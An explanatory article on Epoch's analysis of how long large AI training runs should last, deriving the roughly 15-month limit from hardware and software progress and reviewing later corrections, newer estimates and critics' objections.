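# Epoch's "The Longest Training Run": how long should an AI training run last?

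## What did Epoch claim, and where does the 15-month figure come from?

In August 2022 the research group Epoch (now Epoch AI), which tracks the resources that go into AI, argued in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) that training runs of large models will probably last less than 14 to 15 months. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and so overtakes a rival whose run has gone on too long. It is technically possible to train a model for five years, but the developer would get a better model by the same date, for the same money, by starting later.

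Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu wrote *The longest training run* with Owen Dudney and Anson Ho. A reader of the forum copy asked why they had published it, since it might help developers train more efficiently. Besiroglu answered that large runs were very likely close to the optimum already. Besiroglu also thought the result was useful because, if very long runs aren't worthwhile, the world is unlikely to be surprised by a powerful model trained in secret for years.

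### The terms

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Its length here means calendar time from start to finish. Researchers measure training compute, the amount of computation in a run, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions (Our World in Data, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, 2026). In an interview, Jaime Sevilla estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra took around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of five (Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024).

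Epoch AI breaks down growth in a training run's compute into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. A longer run can look like a cheap way to train a bigger model, because it mostly requires waiting, while more or faster chips cost money up front.

Two trends make a long training run less worthwhile. Hardware price-performance, meaning how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys, rises every year. Software progress also lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance each year, through better algorithms or better data. Many sources call this algorithmic progress, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho considers that name a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from data. To put both trends on one scale, researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency gained from better software and call the product effective compute.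 If new methods halve the compute that a task needs, a run of 10^25 FLOP with those methods has the same effective compute as a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP without them.

Epoch treats both trends as exponential and describes each by a growth rate, g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Something that doubles every year has a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69. Logarithms are convenient here because when two trends multiply each other, their growth rates simply add. (Figures marked "own calculation" below follow from the formulas and inputs of the works named, but those works do not give them.)

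### The basic model

Sevilla and colleagues began with a developer who has a fixed budget and a deadline, T, and who must choose a starting date, S. On that date the developer spends the whole budget on chips, then keeps them running until T. The chips on sale at time S deliver, per dollar and per year,

H(S) = H0 · e^(gH·S)

where H0 is price-performance at time zero and gH is its growth rate. The chips run for T − S years, so by the deadline each dollar has yielded

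F = H(S) · (T − S).

Waiting raises H(S) and shrinks T − S. The best starting date is the one at which a little more waiting neither helps nor hurts, so the derivative of F with respect to S is zero:

dF/dS = H(S) · [gH · (T − S) − 1] = 0

which gives an optimal run length of L = T − S = 1/gH. The budget, the deadline and the starting level of price-performance have all dropped out. Only the growth rate is left, and the faster hardware improves, the shorter the best run.

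The hardware rate comes from an earlier Epoch AI study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) of 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021. They found that computing performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. That is a growth rate of about 0.281 per year, and the optimal run length for hardware alone is the inverse of that rate, roughly 3.6 years. The study's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 2.24 to 2.72 years, gives an optimal run of 3.2 to 3.9 years (own calculation). Performance per dollar has grown faster since 2023, at 49% a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the optimum for hardware alone would be about 2.5 years (own calculation).

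At the 2022 rate, waiting a month to start makes chips a little over 2% better value. A month is less than 1% of a ten-year run, so the better chips more than make up for the lost time. In a one-year run, the delay takes up more than 8% of the time, which outweighs the improvement. The gain and the loss balance at about 43 months, the same 3.6 years as before.

Epoch illustrated the trade-off with a budget of $1 billion, a deadline of 2030 and chips that in 2022 delivered about 6.3 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar. A developer who bought the chips immediately and trained for eight years would get 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, if the chips ran at full speed throughout. Waiting until the middle of 2026 would yield 2.5 × 10^28. Waiting until the start of 2029 would yield only 1.4 × 10^28 (own calculation).

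### Adding software

Hardware progress alone allows runs of several years. The 15-month figure appears only when the model also includes software progress. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that a developer picks the best available training recipe at the start and, as with the chips, keeps it throughout the run. The developer now maximises effective compute, A(S) · H(S) · (T − S), where A is software efficiency and grows at rate gS. Since A and H multiply, their growth rates add, and the same derivation gives L = 1/(gH + gS).

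For gS they turned to image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012, and worked out how much compute later networks needed to match its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less. Spread over seven years, a 44-fold gain is a growth rate of ln 44 / 7 = 0.541, or about 1.7 times a year. The sum is then

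gH + gS = 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822

and 1/0.822 is 1.22 years, or 14.6 months. This is the headline's "14-15 months".

About two thirds of the combined rate is software (own calculation), so the 15-month figure depends more on that one measurement of image classifiers than on progress in chips. Hernandez and Brown noted that the measurement is sensitive to how long the original AlexNet trained. Had its training stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold. That would move the limit only to 15.6 months (own calculation). A bigger worry is whether a rate from image recognition applies to language models at all. Sevilla and colleagues called software their largest uncertainty and suspected that some kinds of progress were faster than their figure, which would shorten the limit. Their other scenarios, with growing budgets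 and with chips added during the run, give limits from 6.5 months to 3.6 years. It is also disputed whether developers really face the choice that the model describes.

### Overtaking without a deadline

The fixed deadline looks like an odd assumption, and Sevilla and colleagues conceded that researchers are often happy to wait longer for a result. But the threshold does not depend on it (own calculation). Suppose instead that a developer has a fixed budget and a target, a certain amount of effective compute, and wants to reach it as early as possible. A run that starts today would take D years. After a delay of s years, the same money does the work faster by a factor of e^(g·s), so the finishing date is

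s + D · e^(−g·s).

For a very short delay, each extra day of waiting makes the finish 1 − g·D days later, so the run finishes earlier exactly when D is longer than 1/g. In that case, the best delay is ln(g·D)/g, and the run then takes 1/g regardless of D.

If g = 0.822 and the planned run is 24 months, a developer who waits 7.3 months can reach the same target on the same budget with 14.6 months of training. The developer finishes after 21.9 months, about two months sooner than by starting immediately. A developer who waits 16 months and trains for eight would finish at the same time as one who starts immediately. If the planned run is 12 months, any delay means a later finish.

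Filan described the situation as a "reverse interest rate", because money is worth more later than it is now. Sevilla agreed, and said that a ten-year training run would be "completely outclassed" by one that began in its last year. This would be an exaggeration if hardware alone improved, since the one-year run would have only about a quarter more compute on the same budget. With software progress included, it would have about 160 times the effective compute of the ten-year run (own calculation).

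Sevilla's historical parallel was the sequencing of human DNA. As Sevilla recalled it, a project from the early 1990s lost to one that started years later with better technology. A commenter on the forum copy instead remembered that the newcomer, Craig Venter's company, forced the public Human Genome Project to adopt its faster method, and that the two finished a first draft at basically the same time. If so, the example also shows that a project already under way can sometimes switch to the better technology.

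The argument is older than large AI models. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from the University of Arizona's observatory dated December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues derived the same rule for scientific computing, also without a deadline. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law, and found a threshold of 18/ln 2, or 26 months. A calculation that would take longer than this finishes sooner if the researchers wait for faster machines, while a shorter one should start immediately. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months on current machines finishes 3.25 months sooner if the researchers first wait a year. In *Simulations*, a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation in physics and chemistry, Frenkel (2012) described a race between a group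 that starts now and a group that waits for a faster computer, and arrived at the same threshold, 2.17 years. GPUs in Epoch's data improved more slowly than the 18-month doubling, so Epoch's limit from hardware alone is longer than 26 months. Software progress, which neither of the older calculations included, brings it down to 15.

### How sharp is the optimum?

An optimum can be a narrow peak or a broad hump, and this one is broad. A run of length ℓ that ends on a given date yields effective compute in proportion to ℓ · e^(−g·ℓ). Write the length as x times the optimum, and the yield as a share of the maximum is x · e^(1−x). With the optimum at 14.6 months, this gives the following (own calculation):

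| Length of run | Multiple of the optimum | Share of the maximum effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months | 0.25 | 53% |
| 7.3 months | 0.5 | 82% |
| 14.6 months | 1 | 100% |
| 29 months | 2 | 74% |
| 44 months | 3 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.2 | 0.6% |

Any run between nine and 22 months gets at least 90% of the effective compute of the best run. A developer who trains for twice the optimal time loses about a quarter of it. That loss is small in this field because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. At that pace, a developer makes up the missing quarter in a little over two months (own calculation).

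So the 15-month figure is a soft limit. A run of 18 or 20 months would not contradict the model, and a developer with another reason to keep going, such as a delay in the next delivery of chips, would lose little effective compute by doing so. There is also little reason to expect developers to choose exactly 14.6 months, since a run half that long loses less than a fifth of the effective compute and produces a result to learn from much earlier. The loss becomes severe only at several times the optimum. The years-long secret run that Besiroglu had in mind falls well inside that range, provided software improves at roughly the assumed rate.

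## How does the limit move with budgets, new hardware and faster software progress?

The 15-month figure assumes that a developer has the same amount of money to spend whenever the run starts. Budgets for the largest runs have grown fast, which is another reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues estimated this growth from an earlier Epoch finding that the compute in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.31 a year. Better chips account for 0.281 of this. They treated the remaining 1.03 as growth in spending, so budgets rise about 2.8-fold a year. Longer runs also contributed to the growth in compute, but based on a few data points, their effect seemed small.

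### Growing budgets

If the developer spends everything on the starting day, a growing budget has the same effect as improving chips. Compute by the deadline is H(S) · I(S) · (T − S), where I is the budget and grows at rate gI. The growth rates add as before:

L = 1/(gH + gI) = 1/1.31 = 0.76 years, or 9.1 months.

With software progress included, the limit falls further:

L = 1/(gH + gI + gS) = 1/(0.281 + 1.03 + 0.541) = 0.54 years, or 6.5 months.

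Both results assume that a training run can't use money that arrives after it starts. Under that assumption, a developer who starts in January can't spend funds raised in June on the run, and so has a strong reason to wait for a bigger budget.

### Adding chips during the run

Sevilla and colleagues then dropped that assumption. A developer can pause a run, save the model's parameters and the state of the training algorithm, and resume on different or additional chips. They called this hardware swapping. It makes no difference when the budget is fixed, because there is one best moment to spend the money. When the budget grows, the developer spends whatever is available at the start and then buys more chips as money comes in. Total compute by the deadline is

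F = H(S) · I(S) · (T − S) + ∫ H(u) · I′(u) · (T − u) du, with u running from S to T.

The first term is the work of the initial chips. In the integral, I′(u) is the rate at which new money arrives at time u. It buys chips at that day's price-performance, and they run for the time that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

H(S) · I(S) · [(gH + gI) · L − 1] − H(S) · I(S) · gI · L = 0.

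The two terms with gI cancel. What remains is gH · L = 1, so the limit returns to 1/gH, or 3.6 years.

An example shows why the budget doesn't affect the limit. Suppose a developer has $100 million now and expects another $9 million over the next month. If the run starts today, the developer spends the $9 million on chips as the money arrives. If the run starts in a month, the $9 million goes to chips that are at best slightly newer and begin work at about the same time. The new money is therefore no reason to wait. Waiting matters only for the $100 million, which would buy slightly better chips with a month less to run.

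### The case added in 2026

For almost four years the report had no proper calculation for a developer who adds chips during the run while software also improves. Epoch added one on 18 May 2026 and credited Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. In this case the developer buys chips as money arrives but keeps the training recipe chosen at the start. The quantity to maximise is A(S) · F, and the best length satisfies

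(1 + gS/(gI + gH)) · gH · L + [gS · gI/(gI + gH)²] · (e^((gI + gH) · L) − 1) = 1.

The equation is easier to read before its terms are collected (own calculation):

gH · L + gS · F/(H(S) · I(S)) = 1.

The 1 on the right is the loss from a short delay, which takes running time from the initial chips. The left side contains the two gains from waiting. The first, gH · L, comes from buying better chips with the money already in hand. The second comes from a better recipe, and it applies to all the compute in the run, including compute from chips the developer has yet to buy. In Epoch's version, the exponential term appears because those later purchases keep growing, while the first term contains everything that rises in proportion to the run's length.

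The 2022 growth rates do give 10.2 months (own calculation). At L = 0.849 years, the two terms on the left side are 0.337 and 0.663, which add up to 1. The sum is 0.84 at nine months, which means the developer should have started earlier, and 1.28 at 12 months, which means it should have started later.

Two of the earlier results are special cases of this equation. The limit is 3.6 years if software doesn't improve and 14.6 months if budgets don't grow. When both grow, the limit is shorter than either, so budget growth does shorten it. At the optimum, about 40% of the run's compute comes from chips bought after the start (own calculation). By starting early, the developer commits that future spending to training methods that are becoming outdated.

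| What improves or grows | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Optimal length | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Makes no difference | 1/gH | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 1/gH | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | Makes no difference | 1/(gH + gS) | 14.6 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | Yes | 2026 equation | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 1/(gH + gI) | 9.1 months |
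| Hardware, software and budgets | No | 1/(gH + gI + gS) | 6.5 months |

### Old figures still in circulation

Outdated numbers for these scenarios still circulate because Epoch corrected its calculations without updating all of the surrounding text. Epoch first gave 2.5 months for the case with growing budgets, better software and no added chips, because the calculation used 3.84 for gI. An edit on 22 September 2022 fixed the simpler case with only hardware and budgets. The 2.5-month figure remained until 28 June 2023, when Epoch changed it to 6.5 months and credited Nick Gabrieli with noticing the mistake. The forum copy still uses the old calculation, a few paragraphs after giving the correct gI value of 1.03.

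The tables on Epoch's site are right, but some of the prose is wrong. The summary still gives "less than 3 months" for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware. That figure probably came from using only hardware and budgets with gI at 3.84, which gives 2.9 months (own calculation). The conclusion still gives a range that begins at 2.5 months, but it should begin at 6.5 months.

The 2026 addition also made a passage in the summary out of date. That passage gives 1.2 years as the limit for developers who can upgrade their hardware, as if budget growth didn't affect the limit in that case either, but the figure holds only for a fixed budget. If a developer's budget grows at the assumed rate, the limit is now 10.2 months, so the "14-15 months" in the report's opening line is too long for the developers it mainly concerns.

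### The 2025 update

The growth rates themselves have also changed. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, reran the case with hardware and software progress for Epoch AI. In place of the old measurement from image recognition, they used an estimate from Epoch's database of notable AI models, which put software progress at 3x a year. Hardware price-performance improved by 1.35x a year. The calculation is then

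L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The 90% interval for the limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, reflecting uncertainty about software progress (2x to 6x) and hardware progress (1.25x to 1.47x). The 2022 figure of 14.6 months lies just above this interval.

Emberson and Edelman left budget growth out of their model because they believed that developers can, with engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. They kept hardware progress in because a developer who buys chips today still gives up the chance to buy better ones later. This follows the 2022 reasoning, in which swapping cancels the effect of the budget. In the 2026 equation, however, the effect does not cancel when the developer cannot change the recipe, so the 8.6-month figure strictly applies only to a fixed budget. With the 2025 inputs and training costs that rise 3.5x a year, the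 rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the equation gives about 6.4 months (own calculation).

Newer hardware figures change the limit only slightly, and far less than the rate of software progress does. If hardware price-performance grows at the 49% a year that Epoch has measured since 2023, the fixed-budget limit falls from 8.6 months to 8.0 (own calculation).

### How fast does software improve?

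Anson Ho reviewed the estimates of software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That includes gains from post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant or a reasoner. If hardware improves 1.35x a year, the limit would be 4.6 months at Ho's best guess, 12.1 months at 2x and 2.8 months at 50x (own calculation).

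Other researchers have reached quite different rates by different methods:

- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the length of task that AI models can complete. The part of its growth that extra compute does not explain implies software progress of about 3.5x a year.
- Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combines many tests into one capability scale and arrives at about 6x.
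- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a capability level. Its title figure is a weighted average, and the author's overall guess is lower, at 20x.
- The newest estimate is lower again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier measurements into a rate of 0.92, or about 2.5x a year.

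Half the weight in Tadepalli's average goes to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers a gain of around 3x a year from the falling price of running open models. That rate applies to running models rather than training them, so the average is only a rough guide here. The limits below (own calculation, except for Emberson and Edelman's row) all assume hardware progress of 1.35x a year.

| Source of the software rate | Software progress per year | Limit |
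|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | 14.3 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x (1.5x to 7.5x) | 9.8 months (16.7 to 5.2) |
| Emberson and Edelman | 3x (2x to 6x) | 8.6 months (14.2 to 6.1) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5x (1.9x to 37x) | 7.7 months (12.4 to 3.1) |
| Epoch AI, benchmark scale | 6x | 5.7 months |
| Ho | 10x (2x to 50x) | 4.6 months (12.1 to 2.8) |
| MIRI | 20x (2x to 200x) | 3.6 months (12.1 to 2.1) |

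The central value of every estimate since 2022 puts the limit below ten months. The choice among these estimates matters less than it appears from the table, because effective compute falls slowly as the run length moves away from the optimum. A developer who plans for 8.6 months gets 79% of the maximum effective compute if software improves tenfold a year, and 95% if it only doubles. A 14.6-month run would get only 36% in the tenfold case (own calculation).

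Ho puts little trust in any of these numbers. Most come from small sets of published models, and developers often keep their training compute secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which, taken literally, is a 244-million-fold efficiency gain per year. Ho assumed in one paper that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho still thought "several times per year" a reasonable estimate, because different methods support it.

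### Would waiting deliver the gain?

Even a perfectly measured rate might be the wrong one for this decision, because the model's input should be how much a developer gains by starting the same project later. Ho gave two reasons to think the published rates measure something else.

Some innovations help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares older and newer training methods at different amounts of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the results are extrapolated to the largest runs, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Tadepalli estimates that the gains in the paper that do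 not depend on scale amount to only about 2.6-fold over 11 years, a growth rate of 0.09 per year.

A developer who starts today already has the transformer, and its advantage grows with the size of the run whether the run starts now or next year, so it is no reason to wait. Waiting adds only what researchers discover in the meantime. In the extreme case where they discovered only small improvements, at a rate of 0.09, the limit would be 31 months (own calculation). A new discovery as important as the transformer would greatly help a developer who had not yet started, but nobody can plan a run around when it will happen. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Ho pointed out that the conclusions extrapolate from them by five orders of magnitude.

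Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the distortion is small in AI companies' own figures, because they probably compare models only a few months apart. Davidson is writing about whether AI could speed up its own development, which raises the same question of what new methods add at a fixed scale. In an example with invented numbers, a new model appears 3.3 times as efficient as last year's methods would be, but the gain is only 2.5 times if the developer compares old and new methods at last year's scale. Using the smaller number lengthens the limit from 8.0 months to 9.9 (own calculation). This is a much milder correction than 31 months, but it rests on a guess about how companies measure progress.

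Ho's other reason is that most of the measured gains may come from better data, including synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer who is behind can wait for a stronger model and learn from it with little compute, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. The very fast catch-up rates are therefore a stronger reason for shorter runs among developers who are behind than among those at the frontier.

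More recent experiments support the emphasis on data, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9x a year. At that rate, the limit is 12.9 months if the developer fixes everything at the start (own calculation).

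Data, however, may be easier to replace during a run than the model design. If the developer fixes only the chips and the model design, and uses the best data available throughout the run, starting early sacrifices less and the limit rises to about 17 months (own calculation). Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, a benefit that measuring efficiency at small scale would not capture.

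OpenAI's latest figures show how uneven progress can be. It published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is not a rate of software progress, since larger runs also reduce log-perplexity. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the main stage of training, and had then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used much more compute. If that is right, a developer in OpenAI's position would have gained little from waiting a few months in 2024 and a great deal from a wait of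 the same length that ended in early 2026. The formula does not capture this difference because it assumes a steady rate of progress.

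## Do developers face the trade-off that the model describes?

Besides a steady rate of progress, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that better chips appear continuously, that a single run bears the whole cost of its chips, that developers work to a deadline and that they keep one training recipe throughout. Critics have disputed all of these assumptions. Some objections concern how developers choose a run's length, while others concern which lengths waste compute. These questions are separate, because a developer who has never heard of the model can still waste compute by training for too long.

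### Chips arrive in generations

In *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), the LessWrong user NickGabs pointed out that new chips come out only every one or two years and that most training runs are shorter than that. A developer who postpones a three-month run by a month will usually find the same chips on sale, so the run will finish later without using better hardware.

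Sevilla and colleagues anticipated this in a note, where they expected their conclusions to hold roughly, with the best length sometimes shifting by a few months to fit the launch dates. The shift can be larger. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and brings two years' worth of improvement at once, while software improves smoothly at the 2022 rate. The best run then lasts from six to 22 months, depending on when the deadline falls (own calculation). If the deadline is a year after a launch, the developer should start on launch day, but if it is only three months after, the developer should use the older chips and train for 22 months.

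The upper end of that range is 1/gS, the limit from software progress alone, because only software improves between chip launches. If software progresses at 3x a year, as in Epoch's 2025 update, the gaps between chip generations could raise the limit from 8.6 months to at most 10.9 months (own calculation). NickGabs is right that a developer who waits a short time often gets no better chips, but the wait still brings better software, which is the larger part of the trade-off.

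### Chips outlast the run

The model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, as if they were worthless afterward. In practice, a developer can use them for the next training run or rent them out, so buying chips shortly before a deadline is much less wasteful than the model implies.

The problem is clearer when a developer rents its chips. If an hour on a chip costs the same however many chips the developer rents at once, a fixed budget buys the same number of chip-hours whether the run lasts a week or a year. The factor T − S then drops out of the formula, leaving the price-performance at the start, which always improves with waiting. As NickGabs noted, the developer should then wait until the last possible moment and rent an enormous number of the best chips. No developer can do this, because only so many chips can work usefully on one model at the same time.

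Sevilla and colleagues accepted much of this. They did not expect their model to apply to a developer who rents a small part of the available capacity, and they agreed that such a developer has a strong incentive to train briefly on many chips. They replied that they cared about the largest runs, and that companies such as Google and Meta usually buy their hardware. But an owner can reuse chips too. Epoch allowed for this in the cost estimates in its own datasets, charging a run only for the share of a two-year period that it took up. By that accounting, a six-month run costs twice as much as a three-month run on the same chips and performs twice the computation, so compute per dollar does not depend on the run's length.

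Because developers can rent or reuse chips, the model has a serious weakness as an explanation of why runs are short. Its limit on run length is much less affected, because these developers have even less reason to train for years. The difficulty of using more chips at once keeps their runs from becoming very short, but the formula does not include it.

A commenter on the forum copy noted that the model also leaves out the cost of electricity, but expected this to make little difference to the best length if chips' energy efficiency improves as fast as their price. That is roughly true when the chips are expensive. If a year's electricity costs a twentieth of the chips' price, the 14.6-month limit falls to 13.8 months. But for one cheaper graphics card in the commenter's example, a year's electricity cost more than the card, and the limit would be about eight months (own calculation).

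### Deadlines and competition

The limit does not depend on a fixed deadline, but Epoch's model still describes developers who time their runs to get the most compute. In practice, developers also want to finish soon and cheaply. Sevilla and colleagues replied that their argument doesn't need anyone to plan this way. If many labs start runs at different times, the AI model trained with the most compute in any given quarter's releases will come from the lab whose run was closest to the optimal length. Labs that train for much longer or shorter will be outclassed, whatever their reasons. Epoch's model would then describe the leading labs, provided that the AI models trained with the most compute are also the most impressive.

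The argument is strongest if labs have similar budgets, but their budgets differ. A developer who trains for twice the optimal time can make up for it with a budget 36% larger than a rival's, an ordinary difference between AI companies. At five times the optimal time, the developer would need about 11 times the rival's budget (own calculation). Competition can therefore rule out runs of several years without pushing developers towards a particular number of months.

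NickGabs accepted that a developer who cares about releasing early as well as about compute will choose a shorter run than one who cares only about compute, so the model could still provide a plausible upper bound on run length.

### Moving a run to new chips and methods

The limit could be higher than the model suggests if a developer does not have to choose between continuing an old run and starting a new one. Developers already save their runs regularly because hardware fails. Sevilla and colleagues cited the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose team could not train on a cluster of 128 machines for more than one or two days without a failure. A developer can resume a saved run on different hardware, and perhaps with a better recipe. If every improvement could be carried over without any drawback, developers would have no reason to delay starting a run.

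Several commenters on the forum copy thought that developers would build on earlier training instead of starting over. One expected some runs to continue through successive upgrades, including changes to the learning method, and attributed short runs to publication incentives and to researchers not yet having settled on the best model designs. Another thought that an existing run could benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one, unless the upgrade was a major change in the model's design or its data. A third suggested that companies in a race would reuse trained models, for instance by adding layers.

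The longest reply argued that such transfers always have drawbacks. New chips may have twice the memory of old ones, or speed up low-precision arithmetic much more than high-precision arithmetic, and this changes which model shapes run efficiently. A model designed for the old chips will leave part of the new ones idle. Lower precision can also make training unstable unless the developer changes the model's design.

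The saved model may also have hidden damage. When training collapsed on BigGAN, an image generator, researchers restarted from a version saved thousands of steps earlier, but training eventually collapsed again. A developer who changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, might unknowingly put a permanent limit on what the model can learn.

How much a developer loses by continuing to train an old model depends on what improves. The commenter thought that if chips stayed much the same and most progress came from data, a developer could keep upgrading one model indefinitely. Starting again might save a third of the compute, which would not be worth it. But a radical change, such as networks whose parameters take only two values, would force the developer to throw the old model away.

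With savings like these, restarting a run can be faster than finishing it. If a new recipe makes training k times as efficient but only a fresh run can use it, starting again finishes sooner as long as the developer has completed less than 1 − 1/k of the old run. That threshold is a third of the run for a saving of a third, and 80% for a fivefold gain (own calculation).

The commenter's most striking example involved a gain of about that size. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Over a ten-month training run, OpenAI's engineers repeatedly changed the model's design and settings and adapted it to new versions of the game. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Rerun needed about a fifth as much training and won 98% of its games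 against the final version of OpenAI Five.

OpenAI's paper says that OpenAI could not have waited and trained only once, because the lessons of the first run had led to the code and training environment that Rerun used. A developer that postpones a run can still benefit from other people's discoveries in the meantime, but it has to wait longer for any that would come from the run itself. In the model, software improves at the same rate whether or not this developer trains anything, so the whole fivefold gain counts as a benefit of waiting.

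Rerun is also an imprecise measure of how much the transfers hurt performance. Much of the original training took place before the engineers had found the better methods, so it would have been inefficient even if every transfer had worked perfectly. To isolate the effect of the transfers, OpenAI would have had to give the old agent as much extra training with the final code as Rerun received, and then compare the two. Still, the example shows that a heavily modified run can end up well behind a fresh one, which is some evidence against the commenters who thought upgrades would have almost no downside.

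### What the 2023 data show

NickGabs also tested the model against records of past runs. The work came out of a mentorship programme that Epoch ran with students from the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2023, and Sevilla gave feedback on it. NickGabs combined several of Epoch's datasets into a list of 746 training runs, but could use only 95 of them in most of the analysis, mainly because the other records did not include the run's length.

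The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, and took place in 2019. NickGabs compared it with four limits from Epoch's model, updated with a newer estimate of software progress: 42.6 months for hardware alone, 9.96 with software, 9.1 with hardware and growing budgets, and 5.4 with all three. The run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit. The excess matters little, because in the model a six-month run gets more than 99% of the effective compute of a 5.4-month run (own calculation).

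The six-month maximum may also be too low. OpenAI Five took ten months from start to finish, so the dataset either omits it or counts only the time the system spent training. A ten-month run would exceed the 9.1-month limit and roughly equal the 9.96-month one, although neither limit accounts for changes to the training recipe during the run.

NickGabs then looked for signs that developers make the trade-off, starting with the age of their chips. On average, a run used a GPU released 2.54 years earlier, which gave about half the computing speed per dollar of the best chip available. The largest runs in the data, those of more than 10^20 FLOP, used even older chips, with an average age of three years.

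The use of old chips is good evidence that developers were not trying to get the most compute per dollar of new hardware, but it doesn't necessarily change the best run length. If a developer always buys chips that are two and a half years old, the chips it can buy still improve at the usual rate while it waits, so the limit on run length stays the same (own calculation). The limit changes only if the developer already owns the chips and would use the same ones after waiting. The records show when a chip was released, but not when the developer bought it.

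If developers face this trade-off, longer runs should use chips with lower price-performance. NickGabs found no such relationship in the full dataset or within any single year except 2016, which had only four data points. But at the 2022 rate of hardware progress, the chips in a six-month run would be only 13% worse than those in a one-week run that ended on the same day (own calculation). A difference that small would be hard to see in 95 runs spread over about ten years, with chips that often trailed the best by a factor of two.

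NickGabs also found that longer runs delivered far more compute per dollar, and concluded that researchers could have gained by training for longer. For runs of more than 100 hours, the statistical fit was very close, with an R² of 0.85. The calculation almost guarantees this result, and NickGabs acknowledged that the correlation was "not really surprising". NickGabs estimated compute as the number of chips times their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and cost as the number of chips times their price. Dividing compute by cost cancels out the number of chips and leaves price-performance multiplied by length. Length dominates the result because it varies by several orders of magnitude in the data.

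The model predicts the same pattern for short runs. With hardware progress alone, a two-month run gets 95% more compute per dollar than a one-month run that ends on the same date (own calculation). The data do show that most runs were far shorter than the length that would get the most out of newly bought chips, presumably because developers went on to use the chips for something else.

Few of these runs can have been at the frontier. The threshold of 10^20 FLOP for the largest group is about half a million times lower than the estimate for Gemini Ultra. Many notable models in Epoch AI's table of run lengths were modest. SciBERT, a 2019 language model for scientific text, took seven days and 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP. RoBERTa Large, one of the bigger language models of that year, easily passed the threshold with five days of training. A university group using whatever chips it has for a week is weak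 evidence of how a company decides when to start a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The tests also left out software progress.

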